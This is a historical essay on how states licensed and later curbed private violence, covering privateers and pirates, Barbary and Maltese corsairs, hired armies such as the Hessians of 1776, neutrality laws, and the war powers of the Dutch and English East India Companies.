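During a war, a foreign government could at least complain to whoever had commissioned a privateer. When peace came, the commissions ended and the crews were out of work. The War of the Spanish Succession, which ended in 1713, left thousands of men with up to ten years' experience of raiding ships and often no other trade. From 1716 to 1726, several thousand pirates attacked shipping across the Atlantic. *Pirates, Markets and Imperial Authority* (Bialuschewski, 2008) reports that many regard this as the most intense outbreak of piracy ever recorded.

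Only some of the pirates were former privateers. Pirates set up a base at New Providence in the Bahamas in 1716. In June 1718 Spain drove English logwood cutters out of the Yucatán, and by Thomson's figures unemployed cutters then made up nine-tenths of the 3,000 pirates at New Providence. Some of the cutters may have served on privateers during the war, but they had since found other work and lost it.

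The British government tried to end the outbreak partly by turning pirates back into privateers. A royal pardon persuaded about 450 men to surrender. Woodes Rogers arrived as governor in July 1718 with a hundred soldiers and four navy ships, too few to defeat the pirates outright. He let those who accepted the pardon keep their loot and commissioned two well-known pirate captains as privateers to defend the island. When war with Spain soon broke out, the Crown offered another amnesty and recruited pirates to raid Spanish ships.

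Thomson sees this as a repeating cycle in which governments licensed raiders in wartime, left them unemployed in peacetime, and pardoned the resulting pirates when they needed raiders again. But privateering reached a new peak in the Seven Years' War, and the peace of 1763 did not produce another outbreak of piracy on the scale of 1716 to 1726. Unemployed crews were evidently not enough to cause one, since pirates also needed places to sell their plunder and repair their ships. Bialuschewski attributes their decline to the loss of friendly ports and the age of their vessels.

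Britain had been closing those ports for some time. In the 1690s the governor of New York, Benjamin Fletcher, sold protection to pirates and dined with them. The Crown replaced him, and in 1699 Parliament authorized courts in the colonies to try pirates without a local jury. In 1721 it made trading with pirates itself a form of piracy. Bialuschewski attributes the change to Britain's interests. Earlier raiders had mostly hurt Spain, but by the early eighteenth century Britain was the leading imperial power and had a large share of overseas trade to lose.

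### The Barbary and Maltese corsairs

In the Mediterranean, governments could not agree on who had the right to issue commissions. *Corsairs*, the region's licensed raiders, sailed from Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli on the Barbary Coast of North Africa, and from Malta, which belonged to a Catholic military order, the Knights of St John. Corsairing in seventeenth-century Tunis resembled English and French privateering in most respects. The state took a tenth of each prize, soldiers sailed with the corsairs, and anyone with money to spare invested in the voyages.

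A privateer was supposed to serve a sovereign in a war, but it was often unclear which sovereign a corsair served or whether there was a war. Algiers, Tunis and Tripoli formally belonged to the Ottoman Empire, but local military leaders ran them, and a country at peace with the sultan could still be at war with Algiers. The grand master of Malta was a vassal of the ruler of Sicily and also answered to the pope.

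Thomson concludes that nobody could determine whether the Barbary and Maltese corsairs were pirates or privateers. Christians and Muslims were almost permanently at war, but a European state could pay in money, weapons or naval stores to have its ships taken off the Barbary list of targets. Religion also did not reliably determine who attacked whom, since many Barbary corsairs were Europeans and Maltese corsairs often attacked Greek Christians.

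*Piracy in World History* (Amirell, Buchan and Hägerdal, 2021) makes the broader point that piracy means illicit violence, so the word only makes sense in relation to a state, or group of states, that decides which violence is allowed. Many people in Asia, Africa and the Americas could see little difference between pirates and the European navies and trading companies that attacked them.

Alejandro Colás, a scholar of international relations, argues that corsairs helped form the rules that European states later used against them. Corsairs held captives for ransom, so governments, churches and merchants on both sides had to deal with each other regularly. In 1580 two friars bought the writer Miguel de Cervantes out of captivity in Algiers for about 300 ducats. In 1642 the English Parliament introduced a one percent tax on imports and exports to pay for freeing captives. The tax raised £70,000,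 but only £11,100 went to ransoms. Parliament also sent an agent, Edmund Cason, to free prisoners in Algiers and Tunis and renew the peace with their rulers.

Later treaties created a system of passes that gave merchant ships safe passage and let corsairs inspect them at sea. By the eighteenth century every European power had made agreements with the North African rulers, in practice recognizing them as sovereigns while still denouncing them as pirates. In Colás's account, these dealings helped develop the ideas of sovereignty, diplomacy and lawful war that Europeans eventually used to judge corsairing uncivilized and illegal.

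The ransom missions, treaties and passes are good evidence that corsairs drew European governments into regular diplomacy with North Africa, but weaker evidence that corsairs shaped international law as a whole. European governments were also making treaties and exchanging envoys with each other, often for reasons unrelated to corsairs.

Treaties gradually left the corsairs with fewer ships to attack, and tribute from smaller trading states was a safer source of income than raiding. Conquest and naval force ended the raiding that remained. Napoleon expelled the Knights from Malta in 1798. A British and Dutch fleet bombarded Algiers in 1816, and France invaded in 1830 and annexed the territory in 1848. With the British navy dominant in the Mediterranean, the other North African rulers had good reason to turn from raiding to trade.

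### The Armed Neutralities of 1780 and 1800

Neutral states with navies of their own could do more than complain. During the American War of Independence, the British seized two Russian ships carrying hemp and flax and held them for a year. In February 1780 Catherine II of Russia responded with a set of rules:

- Neutral ships could trade freely between the ports of countries at war.
- Enemy goods on a neutral ship were safe unless they were contraband, a principle known as "free ships, free goods".
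- Shipbuilding materials were not contraband.
- A blockade was lawful only if it was effective.

Denmark, Sweden, Austria, Portugal, the Two Sicilies and the Netherlands adopted the same rules and agreed to defend them by force if necessary. Their league became known as the Armed Neutrality. Britain was already fighting France, Spain and the Americans and could hardly take on more enemies. Thomson credits the league with largely preventing privateers from attacking neutral ships for the rest of the war. But Catherine had not tried to abolish privateering. Her rules applied to navies as well, and a privateer could follow all of them and still make money by capturing enemy ships.

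Neutral states renewed the league in December 1800, and a British fleet attacked the Danes at Copenhagen the following April. In an agreement of June 1801, Russia gave up "free ships, free goods", while Britain gave up the Rule of 1756 and accepted that privateers could not search merchant ships sailing in convoy. This last promise restricted privateers in particular, but it had little time to work because Britain and France resumed their war in 1803. Thomson describes that year as the most lawless in modern maritime warfare, partly because neither government could control its privateers.

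### Early attempts at abolition

Benjamin Franklin wanted to abolish privateering, although he had commissioned three privateers as the American minister in Paris. According to the naval historian Michael Crawford, Franklin argued in a 1782 essay that the hope of plunder encouraged wars, and that privateering became unprofitable once the enemy armed its merchant ships and sent them in convoys. He added that a country lost the labor of the men who went privateering, and that some of them became robbers when peace came. He also objected to ruining honest traders, whose work benefited everyone.

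In the peace talks with Britain, the American negotiators proposed that in any future war both countries should leave unarmed merchant ships alone and license no privateers against each other's trade. The final treaty included neither promise. Thomas Jefferson put both into a model treaty in 1784, but only Prussia accepted them, in its 1785 treaty with the United States. The two countries were unlikely to fight each other at sea, so they gave up little by agreeing.

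Even so, when the treaty came up for renewal in 1797, U.S. Secretary of State Timothy Pickering had the clause on privateers dropped. He did so because the United States had many merchant ships and a small navy, and privateers were its chief means of hurting a maritime enemy.

In 1792 the French National Assembly made a broader proposal to end attacks on merchant shipping by both navies and privateers. Jefferson, by then Secretary of State, responded favorably. Britain and France went to war the next year. The British continued to capture merchant ships, and France did the same, calling it retaliation.

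American peace societies revived the campaign against privateering after the War of 1812. In an 1820 petition, the Massachusetts Peace Society admitted that by its own reasoning navies should stop seizing private property too, but it asked Congress to start with privateering as the greater evil. Secretary of State John Quincy Adams wanted to end both practices at once, and in 1823 he proposed this to Britain, France and Russia. He thought Britain might agree because it was at peace and privateers from the new Latin American states threatened its trade. France and Russia were sympathetic but would not go ahead without Britain. The talks with Britain failed, though Crawford says the main reasons were unrelated to captures at sea.

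A deeper obstacle was that, from 1797, the United States would give up privateers only if navies also stopped capturing merchant ships. Otherwise, only countries with large navies could keep raiding merchant ships. Britain had the largest navy and did not want to lose that advantage. Regulating privateers avoided this dispute, but only because it let every government keep attacking enemy trade. Neutral ships carried some of that trade, so even privateers who followed the rules had reason to stop them.

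A government could also give up privateering on its own. France announced in 1823 that it would commission no privateers in its war with Spain, but this did not bind it in later wars.

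## Armies for hire and the move to national armies

Rulers had to pay hired soldiers, unlike privateers, who lived on what they captured. Medieval kings hired them anyway because feudal law limited their use of knights abroad. A knight owed roughly forty days of service a year and had no duty to fight outside the country. In the twelfth century English kings began to accept *scutage*, a money payment in place of military service, and used it to hire soldiers from wherever they could find them. By the time of the Hundred Years' War between England and France (1337–1453), French landholders paid rent, and knight service had fallen out of use.

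### Free companies, condottieri and Wallenstein

Many soldiers for hire belonged to free companies, bands that fought for any ruler who paid them. By Thomson's account, these companies flourished between 1300 and 1450. They were most dangerous to an employer who had no other army and had fallen behind with their pay. In 1311 the duke of Athens, a French nobleman who ruled part of Greece, tried to dismiss most of the roughly 6,500 soldiers in the Grand Catalan Company while he still owed them money. They defeated and killed him, seized Athens, and set up their own duchy, which lasted sixty-three years.

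In Italy, cities and princes hired *condottieri*, captains who signed contracts to supply and lead troops. Foreign companies dominated this business until the battle of Marino in 1379, after which Italians took it over. More and more of the captains were nobles. Some captains used their soldiers to win territory, as Francesco Sforza did when he made himself duke of Milan in 1450. Some dukes also hired out their own troops.

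The largest private army belonged to Albrecht von Wallenstein, a Bohemian nobleman who raised troops for the Emperor Ferdinand II during the Thirty Years' War (1618–1648). Thomson quotes a description of it as the biggest private enterprise in Europe before the twentieth century. Armies in that war lived partly on *contributions*, payments extorted from the places they occupied. Wilson explains in *‘Mercenary’ contracts as Fiscal-Military Instruments* that these usually rested on formal agreements with local authorities, who raised the money through their own taxes. A contractor who could collect money this way depended less on his employer. Wallenstein also had some 2,000 square miles of land as a base, and his enemies suspected that he meant to found a state. In 1634 officers loyal to the emperor killed him.

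A ruler could reduce this danger by keeping troops permanently under his own command. Charles VII of France began taking mercenaries into a standing army in 1445. Two centuries later, France had been subsidizing the army of Duke Bernhard of Weimar, and it gradually absorbed his regiments after he died. But standing armies cost money in peacetime, so governments kept them small and sought more men when war came, increasingly by leasing troops from other rulers.

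### How a leased regiment worked

German princes took over much of the contractors' business after the Thirty Years' War. The peace of 1648 had recognized the sovereignty of Germany's lesser rulers, which, according to HistoryNet, made it easy for them to present the trade as legitimate. A prince raised regiments himself and leased them by treaty to a richer government. Thomson dates the first such lease, to Venice, to the 1660s.

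In *Subsidy treaties and troop contracts*, Wilson analyzed nearly 1,000 agreements to supply foreign troops. He estimates that one to two million Swiss served other powers between 1450 and 1850, and that probably more Germans did. Some contracts transferred a regiment permanently, but the regiments that contemporaries called *auxiliaries* went home when the contract ended.

The prince assembled the auxiliaries in agreed numbers at an agreed place, usually at his own expense. They then paraded at a *muster*, a formal inspection, and passed into the hirer's command. From that day the hirer also paid for some or all of their upkeep. The prince still appointed their officers and controlled discipline inside the regiment, and the men remained bound by their oath to him. When the hire ended, they returned to the prince with a second muster and an audit of men, equipment and accounts. Princes often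 complained at this point that the hirer still owed them money.

A prince who leased out troops did not have to join the war. German states leased troops to Venice for its war against the Ottomans in the 1680s without formally becoming its allies. Their contracts often let them stay neutral, and some promised them help if an enemy attacked them because of the lease.

### Hesse-Cassel and the British treaty of 1776

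Hesse-Cassel, a small state in central Germany, earned more from hiring out its army than almost anyone else. For nearly forty years the Netherlands, England and Venice subsidized the army, and in 1727 Britain took over the full cost. Hesse-Cassel's ruler in the 1750s called his troops "our Peru", after the source of Spain's silver.

Britain needed hired troops again in 1775. It had about 8,000 soldiers in its American colonies and thought it needed 20,000 to 25,000 to defeat George Washington's army, according to Baer's *The Decision to Hire German Troops in the War of American Independence* (2015). Catherine II of Russia refused to rent it 20,000 men. The French envoy in Kassel, the Hessian capital, suggested that France hire the landgrave's troops to keep Britain from getting them. Britain nonetheless signed a treaty with the landgrave on January 15, 1776, six days after signing a similar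 one with the Duke of Brunswick. Lowell compares the terms in *The Treaties*.

| | Hesse-Cassel | Brunswick |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 12,000 | 4,300 |
| Payment for raising each man | £7 4s. 4½d. | £7 4s. 4½d. |
| Annual subsidy to the ruler | £108,281 | £11,518 |
| Subsidy per soldier per year | about £9.00 | about £2.70 |
| Subsidy after the troops' return | One year at the same rate | Two years at double the rate |
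| Who handled the soldiers' pay | The landgrave | Britain, directly |
| Payment for men killed or wounded | None | Yes |

Britain paid for nearly everything. Besides the sums in the table, it covered the soldiers' wages and food on the same scale as for its own army. The British directed the campaign, but the Hessians kept their own surgeons and were to stay together under their own general unless the war made this impossible.

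The landgrave profited most. The payments for raising the men and the first year's subsidy work out to about £195,000. He also made Britain settle an old claim from the Seven Years' War for nearly £42,000. Not all of this was profit, since he had to supply the men fully equipped. Because the British government distrusted the other German rulers, it sent their soldiers' wages straight to America, but the landgrave insisted on handling his men's wages himself.

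Most princes earned less than they hoped from hiring out troops, and money was often not their main aim. Wilson gives the example of Hanover, whose ruler supplied the emperor with auxiliaries and in 1692 received the title of elector, which gave him a vote in choosing future emperors. Prussia's ruler obtained the title of king in a similar bargain in 1700. The minister of Anspach, a small state that leased troops to Britain, disliked the trade but defended it as a way to pay off the state's debts, which he called "our worst enemy".

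Brunswick's treaty became notorious for what critics called its blood-money clause. Britain agreed to pay the duke the price of raising a recruit for every man killed, with three wounded men counted as one dead. Lowell thought the money might have covered replacements, but he couldn't see why Britain would then pay for the wounded. The historian Friedrich Kapp believed that Britain paid separately for replacements and that the duke kept the blood money. Wilson regards such clauses as ordinary refunds, since rulers also reimbursed their own company commanders for replacing casualties. This practice explains why the clause seemed normal to the people who signed it, but it doesn't settle whether the duke was paid twice. Lowell thought it was probably impossible to discover how much Britain paid.

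The soldiers bore the risk. By Kapp's count, 12,562 of the 29,875 men the German states sent to America never returned to Germany. Some died, and others deserted or settled in America. Kapp counts 16,992 of the men sent as coming from Hesse-Cassel, but Baer reports newer estimates that put the Hessian contingent between 20,000 and 25,000.

### How many soldiers were foreigners

Thomson collected figures on the share of foreigners in four eighteenth-century armies.

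| Army | Percentage of foreigners |
|---|---|
| Prussia | 34 (1713–40), 66 (1743), 56 (1768), 50 (1786) |
| Britain | 24 (1695), 54 (1701), 38 (1760s), 32 (1778) |
| France | 25 (1756–63), 22 (1789) |
| Spain | 25 (1751), 14 (1799) |

Two of the highest figures call for caution. The Prussian army gave each regiment a recruiting district and, as Wilson points out, counted any man from outside it as "foreign", even if he was a Prussian subject. Wilson puts the foreign share at around 40 percent in 1740 and around half for the rest of the century, so the figure of 66 percent for 1743 looks high.

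The share of foreigners in the British army depends on whether one counts leased regiments. Baer reports at most 10 percent during the Seven Years' War, while Thomson reports 38 percent for the 1760s. Baer counts foreigners in British ranks, and Thomson probably includes whole regiments in British pay. The same difference may explain the figure of 54 percent for 1701, when Britain was hiring Dutch, Hanoverian and Hessian troops for a war with France.

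Even the lower figures show that governments did not expect armies to be national. The estimate for France is also fairly reliable. Wilson finds that foreigners made up 18 to 31 percent of the French infantry from 1643 to 1789. A state could hire foreign troops and hire out its own at the same time. Dutch regiments served German princes while Germans served the Dutch, and about a fifth of the men in Hessian regiments were not from Hesse.

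### The crisis of 1793

The French Revolution challenged this system in two ways. It gave France an army based on citizenship, and the war that followed led the United States to ban foreign governments from recruiting on its soil.

The French revolutionaries held that sovereignty belonged to the nation and that its citizens should defend it. They abolished the foreign regiments in 1792. Too few volunteers came forward, and by 1793 the government could draft unmarried men between eighteen and twenty-five. France still used foreign soldiers. They made up 6.5 percent of its army in 1799, and by Wilson's figures nearly a quarter of the three million men who served Napoleon were not French.

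France and Britain went to war in February 1793. That spring the new French minister to the United States, Edmond-Charles Genêt, landed in Charleston and began hiring Americans as privateers to attack British ships. He also encouraged plans for Americans to seize Louisiana from Spain. The French consul in Charleston then acted as a prize court and condemned a captured British ship. Britain protested that this violated American neutrality, and suggested that French commissions to Americans might also violate American sovereignty.

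The French replied by citing a 1778 treaty in which the United States had promised to admit French warships with their prizes and to keep out prizes that other countries took from France. Thomas Jefferson, the Secretary of State, answered that a promise to refuse these privileges to France's enemies did not grant France the right to arm privateers in American ports. He also argued that only the United States could grant military commissions on its territory, above all to its own citizens.

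On August 7, 1793, Jefferson asked France to return the prizes its privateers had brought into American ports. He later accepted that the United States owed Britain compensation for three ships, but not for any captured after August 7, because by then the government was enforcing its neutrality by arresting privateers, detaining ships and stopping sales of prizes. Jefferson applied much the same test of diligence as the 1907 Hague convention on neutrals.

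Courts were less reliable. Prosecutors charged Gideon Henfield, an American who had served on a French privateer. Two Supreme Court justices and a district judge held that his acts were punishable, even though no statute yet made his service a crime, but the jury acquitted him. Newspapers applauded the jury for defending the right of free men to fight for liberty. The verdict worried President Washington enough that he considered calling Congress into special session.

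### The Neutrality Act and its imitators

Congress passed the Neutrality Act in June 1794. Within the United States, with a few exceptions, it prohibited:

- accepting a commission to serve a foreign state in war
- enlisting in a foreign force or hiring others to enlist
- arming ships for use by a foreign state at war
- organizing a military expedition against a country with which the United States was at peace

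The act stopped other governments from recruiting on American territory, but an American could still travel abroad and enlist there. According to Thomson, the act was the first domestic law anywhere to deal specifically with hostile expeditions. Congress extended the rules in 1817 to cover service with colonies and peoples as well as recognized states, and combined them in a single act the next year.

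Juries could stop the government from enforcing such a law against private expeditions. In 1853 the filibuster William Walker, who later went to Nicaragua, sailed from San Francisco with a few dozen men and invaded northwestern Mexico. When he returned, prosecutors charged him under the Neutrality Act. Congress had removed the legal doubt raised in Henfield's case, but the jurors admired Walker and acquitted him in eight minutes.

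Other countries copied the law slowly. By Thomson's count, at most three states had permanent laws on foreign military service in 1800. About a third of states had them by the middle of the century, and forty-nine, or nearly seven in ten, had them by 1938. Of these, sixteen prohibited recruiting, eight prohibited enlisting and thirteen prohibited both. The rest had more general laws against acts that could provoke another country.

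Governments often kept the right to make exceptions to their bans on foreign enlistment. Britain passed its Foreign Enlistment Act in 1819 after Spain protested that thousands of Britons, mostly discharged soldiers, had joined the rebel armies in South America. In 1835 it suspended the act so that a British legion of 10,000 could fight for the liberal side in Spain's civil war, as Wilson recounts. The act thus let the British government control which foreign wars its subjects joined.

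Thomson concluded that governments passed these laws mainly to gain more authority over their own people, and used neutrality to justify them. To test whether states needed the laws to stay out of other countries' wars, she looked at twenty Latin American states and found that only two passed theirs during a war in the region. This timing supports her conclusion but doesn't prove it, because a government could also pass a neutrality law in peacetime to prepare for the next war.

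### Why governments stopped hiring foreigners

Neutrality laws mostly restricted what a state's own people could do, so they do not explain why governments stopped hiring foreign troops. In *From Mercenary to Citizen Armies*, Avant points out that France and Prussia gave up recruiting foreigners before they restricted their own citizens' service abroad. She also found little evidence of governments that tried to hire mercenaries and failed.

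Avant argues that military defeat discredited the old system, and that reform followed if the ruling coalition was divided or did not feel threatened by reform. France lost the Seven Years' War, and its aristocracy agreed on little except protecting its place in the officer corps. Reformers could therefore change much of the army even before the Revolution brought new people to power.

Prussia is her most important case. In 1806 Napoleon's forces beat the Prussians at Jena and Auerstedt on the same day. The Prussians had nearly twice as many soldiers as the French at Auerstedt, so they did not lose there for lack of men. Their commanders had wasted time and split their forces, and the king had refused to use spies. Conservative officers reasonably concluded that Prussia needed better generals and a more professional army. But a group of reformers already had a plan to connect military service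 with citizenship, and the king appointed them to the commission that investigated the defeat. In 1813 Prussia ended foreign recruitment and made all men liable for service. Its later victories, especially over Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, persuaded other governments that a modern army looked like Prussia's.

Britain held out much longer. Even after it lost the American war, Parliament and the army's officers wanted to keep the existing system, in which gentlemen bought their commissions. Many in Parliament also associated a large citizen army with Oliver Cromwell's military rule. Britain went on hiring foreigners and beat Napoleon with their help.

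Britain hired foreign troops again in the Crimean War. When the government proposed this in 1854, conservatives objected that it would look desperate, annoy other countries, lower British soldiers' morale and attract only men other countries didn't want. Liberals replied that Britain had always used foreign troops and that finding enough men at home would disrupt the labor market. Britain hired 16,500 Germans, Italians and Swiss, but the war ended before any of them fought. This was the last time Britain turned to the old market for foreign soldiers on this scale. Thomson calls it the last time any state raised an army of foreigners, but Austria and Belgium sent foreign legions to support the Emperor Maximilian in Mexico in the 1860s.

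Avant dates Britain's real change to the 1870s, when Edward Cardwell, the war secretary, ended the purchase of commissions and introduced shorter service to build a reserve of trained British soldiers. The Crimean War had exposed the army's failings, and Prussia now offered a successful model. The British case fits her theory less neatly than the Prussian case. Britain had won the Crimean War, so she has to count embarrassment as a shock. Yet defeat in America had produced little reform. In her theory, domestic politics can explain the difference, but with three countries and two conditions it is hard to rule out other explanations.

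Percy (2007), in *Mercenaries*, gives more weight to morality. She argues that a norm against mercenaries has restricted their use since the Middle Ages. People objected that mercenaries fought outside legitimate control and for the wrong motives. In her view, the move to citizen armies cannot be understood without this norm.

The objection about control fits the early history well. Rulers feared the Catalan Company and Wallenstein because nobody could be sure of commanding them. Leasing troops from a prince largely solved that problem, but not the problem of motive. When Britain hired the Hessians, critics in Germany called the deal human trafficking, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *The sale of our children*. Frederick the Great told Voltaire that the landgrave had sold his subjects like cattle. British opponents of the war called the Germans barbarians and saw a plot against English liberty.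 In America, news of the treaties strengthened the case for independence.

However, some of these critics did not object to hiring foreigners as such. Frederick recruited them all over Europe, and at the start of the Seven Years' War he tried to absorb the entire Saxon army. He objected to a prince selling his own people. Baer shows that the British had long, if grudgingly, tolerated German troops in wars against Catholic France. The debate became so bitter in 1775 because the king was using German troops against British subjects.

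Moral criticism was also much older than the change it is meant to explain. Machiavelli attacked mercenaries in the early sixteenth century, but governments kept hiring them for another three hundred years. Liu and Kinsey (2018), in *Challenging the Strength of the Anti-Mercenary Norm*, found broad indifference to mercenaries among policymakers during the Napoleonic and Crimean wars. They attribute the legal restrictions to more basic norms, such as neutrality. The arguments of 1854 partly support this view, since most of the conservative objections were practical.

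Avant therefore explains the timing better. Percy's norm helps to explain why people were receptive to reformers' claim that citizens made better soldiers, even though the battles of 1806 could not prove it. Once armies claimed to embody the nation, a government that hired foreigners had to justify doing so in a way that George II never had to.

The supply of foreign troops for hire was shrinking too. The wars between 1792 and 1866 eliminated most of the small German states that had leased out regiments, and Switzerland restricted foreign service between 1848 and 1870 because it conflicted with Swiss neutrality. Wilson adds that machines freed workers for the army, while empires supplied soldiers from outside Europe. By the late nineteenth century, Britain could recruit in India when it was short of men, without signing a treaty.

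## Trading companies that waged war, 1600 to 1874

German rulers supplied soldiers to kings and to the Dutch East India Company, whose charter let it keep an army in Asia. Several other governments chartered similar companies. The English East India Company conquered the most territory and eventually ruled about a fifth of the world's population.

### What a charter granted

The States General, the federal assembly of the Dutch Republic, created the Dutch East India Company on March 20, 1602, by merging several firms competing for Asian trade. Its charter gave it a twenty-one-year monopoly (Reynders and Gerritsen, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). No other Dutch ship could sail east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Strait of Magellan, on pain of confiscation. Inside that area, the company could sign contracts with local rulers, build forts, keep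 troops, and appoint governors and judges.

The States General kept some control over the company. The company made its contracts in their name, and its governors, judges and soldiers swore loyalty to them as well as to the company. Returning commanders had to give them a written report. But the reports arrived many months after the events, and the state could not use the company's ships, cannon or ammunition without its consent.

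The charter was vaguer about war. *The Rise of the Company-State* says article 35 gave the company an explicit power to wage war, but in translation the article deals with forts and troops and does not mention war. A separate clause covers what happens if Spanish, Portuguese or other enemy ships attack the company and lose ships of their own. Thomson's description of a right to wage "defensive war" is closer to this wording. Another clause let company people recover their losses by whatever means suited the circumstances if foreigners cheated or mistreated them. This amounted to a standing letter of marque, except that the company's own men judged whether they had a grievance and explained themselves to an admiralty board afterwards.

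Even these terms frightened some leading investors, who sold their shares because they had meant to trade peacefully.

The 1600 charter of the English East India Company gave it no explicit war powers. Charles II added them in 1661. The company could then make war or peace with non-Christian rulers, build forts, export munitions from England, and try civil and criminal cases involving its employees and anyone else living under its rule. It still needed the king's permission to fight a Christian ruler.

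English merchants also had more ordinary reasons to want a charter. If they organized without one, the Crown could punish them for unlawful assembly, and they could not sue or own property as a body. A charter also served as a warning to foreign governments that the Crown might retaliate if they harmed the company.

### Why rulers let merchants keep armies

Few European governments in 1600 could afford to defend merchants on the other side of the world. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, argue that company-states did this better than the alternatives. Merchants had usually pooled their money for one voyage at a time, and each was liable for all the debts. A company with permanent capital could survive a failed voyage and afford its own army and navy instead of paying others for protection. Company-states also found ways to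 manage employees they could not watch. The English East India Company let its staff trade on their own account. The Hudson's Bay Company, founded in 1670 to trade in North American furs, paid bonuses, searched supply ships and intercepted private letters.

Portugal's king ran the Asian trade directly. He paid for its defense, while his officials, who served three-year terms, diverted as much of the revenue as they could to themselves. Between 1641 and 1663 the Dutch company took Malacca, Colombo and the ports of India's Malabar coast from the Portuguese. French kings did found companies, but kept control of them and broke their promises to investors. The shares became so unattractive that nobles could buy them instead of paying a fine.

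The companies defended their monopolies by citing the cost of protection. They argued that if anyone could trade, rival merchants would benefit from the forts without paying for them, and nobody would build any. Thomson cites a reply by Anderson and Tollison, who thought the forts mainly kept competitors out. They pointed out that companies claimed to need forts against hostile natives while selling those same people cannon. English taxpayers also paid for some of the protection. The Royal Navy's main daily task in Indian waters was looking for merchants who broke the company's monopoly, and its captains shared the proceeds of the ships they seized with the company.

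Both sides were partly right. The Portuguese did try to keep the Dutch out of Asia by force, but the Dutch traders' military spending rose from 30 percent of the cost of their voyages before the merger to between 50 and 70 percent afterwards. Forts in the Moluccas, the Spice Islands of eastern Indonesia, cost almost a third of the company's initial capital between 1605 and 1612.

But the company also used its forces against the islanders. In 1621 it conquered the Banda Islands, enslaved the inhabitants and executed their leaders. It later fought a five-year war in the Moluccas, where people had revolted because it uprooted their clove trees to control the supply. Uprooting trees did not protect Dutch ships, so Anderson and Tollison's explanation is the better one, at least in the Spice Islands. The Hudson's Bay Company, by contrast, had a monopoly but hardly any soldiers. Men hired as tailors,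 masons, blacksmiths and laborers garrisoned one of its forts.

Critics of the companies seldom objected to their armies. They wanted a share of the trade.

### Grotius's defense of private war

In February 1603 Captain Jacob van Heemskerck, who worked for one of the firms that had merged into the Dutch East India Company, captured the Portuguese ship *Santa Catarina* in the Strait of Singapore. The ship and her cargo sold for more than three million guilders, about £300,000. Van Heemskerck had no privateering commission, and his employers had forbidden him to use force except in self-defense or to recover losses. An Amsterdam court nevertheless awarded the prize to the company and the crew. The directors also wanted to win over the public and foreign kings, so they asked Hugo Grotius, a 21-year-old lawyer, for a short pamphlet, but he wrote a long treatise on the law of war, as van Ittersum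 (2006) recounts in *Grotius on Prize and Booty*.

Grotius argued, first, that van Heemskerck had acted for a sovereign Dutch state in a public war. Few foreign lawyers would have agreed, since the Dutch were still in revolt against the king of Spain and Portugal. But Grotius also argued that the capture was lawful "even if the war were a private war", in the words that Liberty Fund's *Grotius & the Freedom of the Seas* quotes. This argument runs roughly as follows:

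1. People have a natural right to defend themselves and to enforce natural law.
2. Natural law entitles all free peoples to trade and to sail the seas.
3. An injured person should normally go to a judge, but the high seas and many foreign ports had no effective judge.
4. Where there is no judge, injured people may enforce their own rights, and so may a company of merchants.
5. The Portuguese had used violence and threats to keep the Dutch out of Asian trade, so the company could fight them and take compensation from what it captured.

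The facts of the case fit this argument awkwardly, because Grotius admitted that the Portuguese had never harmed van Heemskerck, his crew or his ships. He relied on injuries to others, such as the execution of seventeen Dutch sailors at Macao, and on business lost when a Portuguese fleet devastated islands where van Heemskerck hoped to trade. If lost business counts as an injury, almost any merchant with an aggressive competitor has grounds for war.

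A more basic problem is that the argument lets a company judge its own case, and its rivals could use the same reasoning against it. Grotius also applied the principle of free trade inconsistently, since he drafted letters for the directors asking Asian rulers to sell their spices only to the Dutch.

Eric Wilson's *The dangerous classes* (2010) connects the argument to Grotius's view that different bodies within a state could each hold some of its sovereignty. The French jurist Jean Bodin, by contrast, thought that sovereignty could not be divided. The company's right to fight did not depend on a charter, whether it came from its members' natural rights or from its own share of sovereignty, so a government could not remove it by revoking the charter. Any company, including a modern AI company, could therefore claim the same right where no court could help.

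Grotius published only one chapter, in 1609, as *Mare Liberum* (The Free Sea), and it did not mention the *Santa Catarina*. The rest stayed in manuscript until the nineteenth century, so few rulers can have known the whole argument. In practice, rulers treated a company's military powers as something they had granted.

### Ventures a king could disown

Rulers used companies for plausible deniability too. Thomson quotes advice to James I about the Virginia Company, which he chartered in 1606 to settle land that Spain claimed. If the Spanish complained or the colony failed, he could call it "the attempt of private gentlemen", and if it succeeded, he could claim what the colonists had won.

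The pretense was unconvincing, since James wrote the colony's constitution and appointed the company's governing council. Some of the company's leaders wanted a freer government for Virginia, and the company rejected his candidates for treasurer. It no longer suited him, so in 1624 he revoked its charter and made Virginia a royal province.

James I benefited from the same ambiguity in Asia. In 1622 the English East India Company helped the shah of Persia capture Hormuz from the Portuguese, in return for half the spoils and half the port's customs duties. More than a thousand men died on the English and Persian side. England and Portugal were at peace, so the government had to decide whether the company had committed piracy. The company paid the king and the Lord High Admiral £10,000 each as their share of the prizes, and then received control of the Persian trade.

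Companies could use the ambiguity too. In 1644 the directors of the Dutch company told the States General that its Asian strongholds were the property of private merchants, who could sell them to anyone, even the king of Spain. The company's forces also kept attacking the Portuguese for a year after the two countries ratified a truce in 1641. The company finally had to send a fleet to make its own men stop, and the fleet's commander forced them to pay damages for the delay.

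In 1741 the Hudson's Bay Company reluctantly agreed to let two Royal Navy ships spend the winter at one of its forts. When they arrived, the company's agent fired a volley across their bows, and the naval commander had to negotiate for permission to house his crew.

### The English company in India

The English company was at first much weaker than the Mughal emperor, who ruled most of India. In 1688, tired of what it saw as harassment by local rulers, it strengthened Bombay's defenses and interfered with Mughal shipping. The Mughals seized its trading posts, imprisoned its agents and attacked Bombay. The company had to accept humiliating terms and pay a large fine.

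Mughal power declined in the following century, while wars with France brought more European troops and trained officers to India. When their governments went to war in 1744, the English and French companies both asked to keep Asia neutral, but the naval commanders had orders to fight and hoped for prize money. Britain and France made peace in 1748, but the companies fought again from 1749, when they backed rival candidates to govern parts of southern India. They made peace in 1754, after the directors in Europe had lost patience with the cost.

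In 1757 the English company quarreled with the nawab, or ruler, of Bengal over its trading privileges and compensation for his attacks on its posts. The company plotted with two of his generals to overthrow him. At the battle of Plassey the generals kept their large armies out of the fighting, and the company won. It installed a new nawab, who gave it the exclusive right to trade throughout eastern India.

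The company soon went to war with another nawab it had installed, because he abolished all of Bengal's internal customs duties. Company employees supplemented their low pay through private trade, and their exemption from the duties had given them an advantage over other merchants. The company's victory at Buxar in 1764 left it in control of Bengal. Phillips and Sharman regard private trading as one way the company kept its employees' interests in line with its own. In Bengal, private trading had the opposite effect, because the company took on the expense of a war to protect its employees' profits.

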